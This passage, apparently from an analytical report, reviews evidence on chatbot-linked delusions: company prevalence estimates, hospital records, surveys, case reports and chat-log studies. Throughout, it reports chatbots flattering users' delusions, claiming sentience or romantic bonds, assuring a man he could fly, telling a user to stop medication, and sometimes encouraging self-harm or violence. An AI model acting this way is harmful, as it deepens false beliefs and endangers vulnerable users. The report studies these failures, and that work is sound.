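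Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This rating mostly describes Claude's replies, which the user may not have believed. When the potential was moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that the user had adopted the belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on it. They found such signs in about 720 conversations, which is 0.048% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and roughly a tenth of the 7,200 with moderate or severe potential. Some of these users had apparently ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief.

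The narrow confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, and classification errors could matter more. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Sharma and colleagues could check the classifier for actual distortion on only a handful of real cases. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of the 7,200 conversations, that alone would produce all 720 cases. They think false alarms were rare, because frequent ones would have produced many more detections. They consider their figure a likely lower bound, since people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. That is reasonable, but false alarms would inflate the figure, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

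### Vulnerable users and risky topics

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make harm more likely but are not harmful in themselves. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Factor | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 300 conversations |
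| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to it as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

The potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions generally rose with the severity of each factor, most steadily for vulnerability and dependency. In conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual harm, such as a user adopting a false belief or acting on bad advice, also became more common as each factor grew more severe. Vulnerability was the most common factor, but authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with these signs.

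These associations don't show that the factors cause harm. The same model rated the factors and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on both. The order of events is also unclear. Someone might believe Claude because they see it as a god, or come to see it as a god because it keeps confirming that they are a prophet.

Rates also differed greatly by topic. According to the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion (Anthropic's summary gives 9.5%). The rate was 5% to 6% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Signs of actual harm were most common in conversations about society and culture, at about 0.65%, followed by relationships at 0.57% and health at 0.34%.

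Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many people use Claude to write code. If more programmers started using Claude, the rate would fall even if no one became safer. The differences between topics also don't show that people who ask about relationships are more susceptible, because Claude has few chances to confirm a delusion in a conversation about a broken spreadsheet.

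Most often, a user brought a suspicion or a grand idea and asked for confirmation, and Claude responded with flattery and agreement. Claude rarely invented the false belief itself. In most groups of similar conversations, the user's beliefs escalated after Claude agreed. Some of these users may have been nearly certain already.

The study also supports an assumption behind Williams and colleagues' simulations, that some users reward harmful replies. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. People who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

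### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates for both users and messages. The last column shows how many people each user rate would represent among 800 million weekly users, a calculation The Decoder also made.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
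| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The message rate for suicide also uses a broader definition than the user rate, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI warns that its figures include some false alarms and may change materially. If its system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points.

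More recent publications have not updated these rates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. At the old rate of 0.07%, that would be more than 630,000 people, but OpenAI had since changed its models.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured the chatbot's behaviour rather than the users' condition. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance. The rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in difficult tests on relationships. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

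### Why these are not effects of persuasion

None of these rates measures a causal effect, Y(1) − Y(0), because the companies have no comparison group of similar people who did not use the chatbot. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and some people with these conditions now use ChatGPT.

Suppose 0.3% of users are in a psychotic or manic episode in any given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and a quarter of them write something that reveals it. Then 0.075% of users would show signs even if ChatGPT had never changed anyone's beliefs. The published rate would still be 0.07% if ChatGPT had instead caused a tenth of the cases OpenAI estimates, which would be 56,000 people in one week.

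The rate could even rise because a chatbot became more helpful, since OpenAI would detect more people in crisis if they found it comforting and came back more often. The Claude study is somewhat closer to measuring influence because it looked for users who credited the chatbot with changing their view. But someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" might have reached the same conclusion through a web forum.

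### Conversations, messages and users

The 0.048% from the Claude study is a share of conversations, while the 0.07% from OpenAI is a share of people active in a given week, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither measures the share of people affected over a year.

Suppose 10,000 people average 200 conversations each in a year, or 2 million in total, and 0.05% of these conversations, or 1,000, show a false belief taking hold. The number of people affected depends on how those 1,000 conversations are distributed among the 10,000 people.

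| How the 1,000 conversations are divided | People affected | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all users | About 950 | 9.5% |
| 20 people have 50 each | 20 | 0.2% |
| 5 people have 200 each | 5 | 0.05% |
| One person has all 1,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

The conversation rate understates the yearly rate per person by a factor of 190 in the first case. It overstates the yearly rate by a factor of five in the last case, where one person has about three such conversations a day.

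Weekly rates have a similar problem. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were always different people. That range is too wide to be useful. Counting diagnosed patients avoids this problem, as in the hospital study that Dolan (2026) describes in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*.

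A random sample of conversations also over-represents heavy users, because someone with 100 conversations has far more chances to appear in it than someone with one. When Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations for its guidance study and kept one per person, about 639,000 remained.

### Emotional use and time spent

Two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured how much time people spend with ChatGPT and what they use it for. The studies covered emotional use and well-being, not false beliefs, but they offer some of the best evidence on how much exposure people get to a chatbot.

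*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in over 3 million conversations. It focused on about 6,000 people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. For most of these people, most cues appeared in under 1% of their conversations or not at all. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in over half of conversations for a few people.

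Everyone in this group used the chatbot heavily for at least a day, yet emotional use was concentrated in a small minority, so heavy use alone is a poor explanation for that concentration. The minority may have had different needs or personalities, or may have kept up their heavy use for longer.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week randomized trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

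Phang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialized less, and reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use, after adjusting for their starting levels. When the researchers divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users had significant declines in socializing and increases in dependence and problematic use.

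The researchers randomized the version of ChatGPT and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely or dependent people may have talked more because of how they felt. The correlation between time spent and change in socializing was −0.22, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change even if the association was entirely causal.

People who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09 between socializing and use. By the end, they tended to socialize a little more than before, while people who had been sociable at the start tended to socialize less. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be regression to the mean.

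The trial's randomization changed the dose only indirectly. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Researchers could use these differences to estimate the effect of extra time, but a voice might also affect people in other ways. Comparing voice and text users who spent equal time could also mislead, because ten minutes a day was more unusual for a text user than for a voice user, so the two may have been different kinds of people.

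The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT made people better or worse off overall, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but the season could have caused these changes.

Participants in the trial also spent little time with the chatbot. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes, or about 13 hours over the four weeks. Some Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues talked to it for up to eight hours a day, a rate that would exceed 13 hours in two days.

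### Susceptibility, heavy use or both

The invented numbers below show how harm would be distributed if it depended on susceptibility, heavy use or both. Each is the number of people per million who would develop a serious false belief because of a chatbot in a year.

| Explanation | Typical person, 1 hour a week | Typical person, 20 hours | Vulnerable person, 1 hour | Vulnerable person, 20 hours |
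|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use alone | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Susceptibility alone | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Both, multiplying each other | 1 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

When the two factors multiply, they concentrate the risk far more than either would alone. Vulnerable people may also be more likely to become heavy users, which would put more of them in the last column.

The evidence best fits a mixture. Emotional use varied widely even among heavy users, which suggests that the person matters. In the trial, worse outcomes were associated with both longer use and personal characteristics. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. People who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent, as did those who trusted ChatGPT more, though the researchers measured trust only at the end, so it could have resulted from the month's conversations.

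These records don't settle the question for false beliefs, because a manic episode can cause both heavy use and delusions. Classifiers can also make heavy use look more dangerous than it is. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000 will wrongly flag about 1% of conversations with 10 messages and 18% of those with 200. Phang and colleagues note this bias in their method and adjust for it in an appendix.

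### What companies could release

Companies could resolve the denominator problem without releasing transcripts by publishing how many users had one flagged conversation in a year, how many had two to five, and so on. Even the average number of messages that flagged users send would help. OpenAI's rates imply that if these users send as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If they send three times as many, the share is about one in 21. Readers can't tell from the published figures which estimate is closer.

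To help tell whether heavy chatbot use causes delusions or results from them, companies could report users' hours on the chatbot in the weeks before the first sign of a delusion, compared with similar users who never showed one. If use rose only after the first sign, the delusion probably caused the increase. If it rose well before, heavy use is a more plausible cause, though an illness can begin before anyone writes about it. Clinicians should also check random samples of flagged and unflagged users to estimate how many flags are false alarms and how many cases the flagging system misses.

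Even complete usage records would lack a comparison group, but companies could create one when they release an update. OpenAI says its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but that figure doesn't show whether fewer users became delusional. If OpenAI had given the update to a random half of users a few weeks early, it could have compared the two halves. Detecting a fall from 0.07% to 0.06% with 80% power takes about 1 million people in each group, far more than any academic experiment could recruit but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

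Phang and colleagues believe users should know about and agree to experiments on their emotional well-being. This requirement would make the sample smaller and less typical. Researchers would also need to measure outcomes outside the chat, because a user whose chatbot stops confirming a delusion may abandon the belief or may just stop mentioning it. Sharma and colleagues, like Anthropic, recommend follow-up interviews, which could help distinguish the two.

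## Clinical records, case reports and the chat logs of affected users

Hospitals count patients rather than conversations, and their notes describe what happened to those patients away from the chatbot. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had worsened their psychotic symptoms.

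### The Vanderbilt records

The search covered notes from December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched, to April 2026. A program selected notes with AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes, discarded incidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Median age | In a first psychotic episode | Previously in a psychiatric hospital |
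|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 61% | 57% |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 36.5 | 29% | 79% |
| Ordinary chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 29 | 18% | 82% |

The middle group is a useful comparison because a delusion can involve AI even if the patient has never used a chatbot. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a 1919 paper about patients who believed in an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires connected to their beds.

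First episodes were significantly more common in the AI psychosis group than in either of the other groups. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that early psychosis is confusing, so people look for answers to what they are experiencing, and a chatbot always gives one. Age could also explain the difference, since psychosis usually begins in young adults, who also use chatbots a lot, and the published comparison did not adjust for age. Clinicians may also ask more questions when they meet a patient for the first time, which would make them more likely to learn about chatbot use.

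The researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played. In 18 of the 28 cases (64%) it was an "amplifier", which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in three (11%) it was a "catalyst", which set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. With so few patients, the true share of catalyst cases could be from about 2% to 28%.

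Most of the patients in a first psychotic episode had needed psychiatric care before, which helps explain why only 11% of the cases had a catalyst even though 61% of the patients were in a first episode. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had been outpatients and at least five had been in hospital. Someone with a long history of depression whose first delusions followed months of chatbot use would not count as previously healthy. The low number of catalysts therefore shows that few of these patients had been well beforehand, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots rarely bring on a first psychosis.

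The 0.013% figure understates the rate among people with psychotic disorders, because the 28 patients all had one but the 215,712 include everyone the hospital treated for any mental health problem. If one in 20 had a psychotic disorder, for example, the rate among those patients would be 0.26%. Bergson and colleagues say their estimate converges with OpenAI's weekly rates of possible psychosis or mania, but any resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the two have different denominators and cover different lengths of time.

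The search also missed anyone who never saw a clinician or never mentioned a chatbot, and anyone whose clinician didn't write it down. It covered one medical centre, and nobody has clinically validated the researchers' rating system. The count could also be too high, since a clinician who blamed ChatGPT in a note may only have been repeating a family's theory. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 interactions after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. That is consistent with sycophancy being harmful, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were also growing.

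### Denmark, and a survey of blog readers

A Danish team had already tried a similar search, described in Aarhus University's *New research*. The team screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The words were in the notes of only 126 patients, although far more must have used a chatbot. For 38 of the 126, chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. The largest group of these, 11 patients, had delusions, and others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some of the 126 used a chatbot in ways that may have helped, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

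Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He may well be right, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. But without routine questions, the records can't show what share of patients who use chatbots come to harm, because clinicians have more reason to write about harmful use than harmless use. The Aarhus researchers say their study does not establish cause.

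To reach people who never see a clinician, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2025 for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He didn't tell them the topic beforehand, and 4,156 replied. He asked whether they or anyone close to them, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. Assuming that each reader knew about 150 such people, that is 77 in 623,400, or about 1 in 8,000, which Alexander rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year.

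He checked the method by asking how many of the same people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that readers can count their acquaintances reasonably well, but a psychotic episode is easier to hide than a name.

Sixty of the cases were clear enough to classify and seemed at least loosely to fit.

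| What the reader said about the person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and had picked up odd ideas but was otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now seemed truly psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group meets Alexander's strict definition, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000 people a year. That estimate is based on six second-hand reports, and "no known risk factor" means only that the reader reporting the case did not mention one.

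The available rates have very different denominators:

| Source | What counts as a case | Cases | Out of | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% | 40 months |
| Aarhus University | Any apparent harm | 38 | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.070% | 33 months |
| Aarhus University | Delusions | 11 | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.020% | 33 months |
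| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | Signs that others noticed | 77 | About 623,400 acquaintances | 0.012% | About a year |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | New psychosis, no known risk factor | About 6 in 60 of the above | About 623,400 acquaintances | 0.001% | About a year |

The Vanderbilt rate and Alexander's loose rate are hard to reconcile, even though the figures are almost identical. The Vanderbilt rate covers 40 months, so it comes to roughly 1 in 26,000 a year, about a third of the rate Alexander found among readers' acquaintances. Yet psychiatric patients should have a much higher rate than other people. Either the hospital's notes miss most cases, or the readers counted many that no psychiatrist would. Both are probably partly true.

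### Signs of risk among young adults

Clinics see people once they are ill. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux instead surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 on a platform for paid online studies. They used a screening questionnaire to divide the 846 who had used generative AI into 241 at elevated risk of psychosis and 605 at low risk. A high score means that a clinician would be more likely to find someone at risk, not that the person is ill.

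The elevated-risk group was no more likely to have tried AI, but 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. Their odds of regarding it as a therapist were also about three times as high. More susceptible people may therefore also be more heavily exposed. The survey can't show whether symptoms lead to heavy use or result from it.

People at elevated risk were also much more likely to report experiences resembling delusions. For example, 28% agreed that AI can reveal the truth that they are a special, unique or powerful person, compared with 9% of the low-risk group. But the low-risk group was two and a half times as large, so it accounted for 53 of the 121 people who agreed. Some of those 53 probably answered carelessly or took the statement as harmless encouragement. Even so, looking for these beliefs only among people at elevated risk would miss nearly half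 of those who reported them.

### The course of a spiral

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis and gradually moved on to deeply personal matters, at first asking for advice on self-development.

Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he developed a severe manic episode with delusions of grandeur and of reference (the belief that unrelated events are about oneself). The delusions centred on the US tariffs of April 2025. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about his ideas.

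As his behaviour became more erratic, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Doctors found no physical illness or history of drug use. Staff gave him benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, against his will. The mania and delusions gradually faded after he left. Seven months later he had no psychiatric symptoms and a full-time job.

This is about as clean as a case report gets, and Østergaard takes it as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. However, everyone with bipolar disorder has a first manic episode, often in their twenties, and many have no history of the disorder before then. Heavy chatbot use could also have been an early symptom. Alexander points out that lost sleep is both an effect and a cause of mania, so a chatbot that keeps someone awake could speed up an episode that was already starting.

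Other cases have more obvious risk factors. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic or manic but had a history of depression and anxiety, took stimulants and had been losing sleep. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) reports that she had worked on language models and hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. "You're not crazy," the chatbot told her. "You're at the edge of something."

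*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. His chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but Shah and Morrin regard it as one of several factors and not the main cause.

Press accounts usually include less about earlier illness. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a 42-year-old accountant in New York who came to believe he was living in a simulation after weeks of talking to ChatGPT. He asked whether he could fly if he jumped from the top of a 19-storey building and believed with all his soul that he could, and ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall. The delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions, but the account does not mention whether he had been ill before.

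### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Case notes rarely preserve what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. Some answered a survey publicized through announcements, social media and word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally.

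The Human Line Project has gathered roughly 300 cases from people who sought out the group or were referred to it. These cases can be used to study what happens in a spiral, but not to estimate how common spirals are, because 300 could be half of all cases or one in a thousand. People who recovered, realized what had happened and felt able to talk about it are probably also over-represented.

The 19 participants exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each with their chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, while conversations in the experiment with 76,977 UK adults averaged seven turns.

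The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a language model to label the logs. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample of 560 judgements. It marked 15.5% of users' messages as delusional and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

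After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far along the conversation already was. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. The researchers accept that these messages may keep people talking, but also that people who are already absorbed may steer the conversation towards love and consciousness.

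The chatbot often followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. The paper gives two figures, 33% and 17%, for how often a chatbot encouraged violence after a user had expressed violent thoughts. Either rate is alarming, though the 82 messages expressing such thoughts came from very few people.

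The study has no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Flattery appeared in over 70% of the chatbots' messages, but someone who spent a year happily writing a novel with GPT-4o might have received just as much. To find out which messages are dangerous, researchers would need to compare these logs with those of people who talked to chatbots for as long and stayed well.

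### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Much of the same team then tested whether later models would have replied differently. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users. At each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and asked it to reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. They did not add the new reply to the conversation, so each later test still used the original chatbot's replies.

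The table shows how often the replies showed three kinds of behaviour.

| Source of replies | Encouraging or sharing delusions | Claiming a personal bond | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but it did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so some improvement was likely through regression to the mean, and the original conversations are an unfair baseline. GPT-5.4 still gave about two-thirds fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o did in the second run.

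Progress was uneven between and within companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64% of the time, more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a personal bond in 27% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and the results don't show a trend steady enough to predict how the newer models would do.

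Chatbots failed to discourage self-harm more often in longer conversations. When the researchers put another 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the failure rate after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests its chatbot only on short exchanges will therefore underestimate the risk to its heaviest users.

The test begins in the middle of a spiral that another chatbot helped to build. This makes it harder than real use for a model that would never have told a user that it was conscious, because the model has to reply to someone who has believed this for weeks. The test is also easier in one way, because the model gives only one reply at a time and cannot start a spiral of its own. Moore and colleagues measured only the replies, so they can't say whether better replies would have weakened a user's beliefs.

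### Amplifier or cause

Some psychiatrists doubt that chatbots are making many healthy people ill. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Torous helped devise the categories that Bergson and colleagues used. The Bergson results and Alexander's survey fit his view reasonably well, since most of the people they counted had an earlier illness or an obvious risk factor.

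Yet a clinic could easily miss a real effect the size of Alexander's strict estimate. Suppose that 30 people in every 100,000 have a first psychotic episode in an ordinary year, and chatbots add one more. A clinic that usually sees 100 such patients a year would see about 103, and its yearly count varies by more than that by chance. Vanderbilt, where the researchers began their search after noticing more patients with delusions involving AI, recorded fewer than one case of AI psychosis a month.

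Hospital records are also a poor place to look for ordinary users. People with an earlier illness are more likely to be in care already, so they will dominate any count of patients. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users whose "spiritual awakening" experiences can be profound and destabilizing, though nobody recognizes them as mental illness. The 16 people in Alexander's survey who had picked up odd ideas but stayed mostly normal would not appear in these records either.

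Clinical records would also miss a false belief that chatbots had made popular, although they can reveal strange private beliefs. As Alexander explains, psychiatrists generally don't count a belief as a delusion if it is common in the person's culture. If chatbots convinced a thousand people of the same conspiracy theory, clinicians would probably call it a conspiracy theory, though they might diagnose delusions if each person came to believe a different one.

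Part of the dispute is about the word "cause". Taylor, who heads psychiatry at Michigan Medicine, observes in its *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often starts when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, acts on an underlying vulnerability. If a chatbot can be such a trigger, it is a cause even though the vulnerability came first. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar account in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, in which the user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors. A chatbot that only makes an episode worse also has a causal effect, and the harm is serious if someone who would have had a mild episode instead loses a job and a marriage.

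The evidence so far suggests that a minority of the affected people who reach clinicians would have stayed well without a chatbot, and perhaps a larger share of those who don't, but the proportions are still disputed. Following patients for several years would help. If people whose first episode came during heavy chatbot use relapse as often as other first-episode patients, most of them probably had an underlying illness. If they stay well, as the Danish student had after seven months, the chatbot looks more like the main cause.

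### Whether a spiral is persuasion

A chatbot in a spiral usually has no position of its own to defend. ChatGPT was not trying to promote a resistance movement against tariffs, and in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the idea most often came from the user. Agreeing with a user hardly counts as persuasion if persuasion means trying to change someone's mind.

Alexander compares the process to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which a psychotic person's delusion spreads to someone who lives with them and sees few other people. He suggests that the user proposes an odd idea, the chatbot returns it slightly stronger, and the exchange repeats until both seem convinced. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a similar proposal, that chatbots "actively co-construct and elaborate" delusions over a long personal exchange, but stresses that the evidence cannot yet establish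 causation.

Bergson and colleagues had a category for this, "coauthor", and put none of their 28 patients in it. That is weak evidence against the idea, because they worked from clinicians' notes. The chat logs do record who wrote what, and they contain many exchanges in which the chatbot expanded on a user's thought and told them it had grand implications.

A chatbot that agrees with a user can still change what the user believes, and that change counts as an individual effect no matter who thought of the idea first. In the Bayesian model of Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that aims only to agree can lead a user to near-certainty. Some chatbots have also gone beyond agreeing. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a woman's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. Such instructions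 push a user to change his behaviour, even if nobody intended that.

In most of the experiments on political messages, researchers measured how far people moved towards a position the sender had chosen, whereas in a spiral, the user moves further in a direction they were already leaning. Trust in AI could make people more open to both kinds of influence, but nobody has measured both in the same people.
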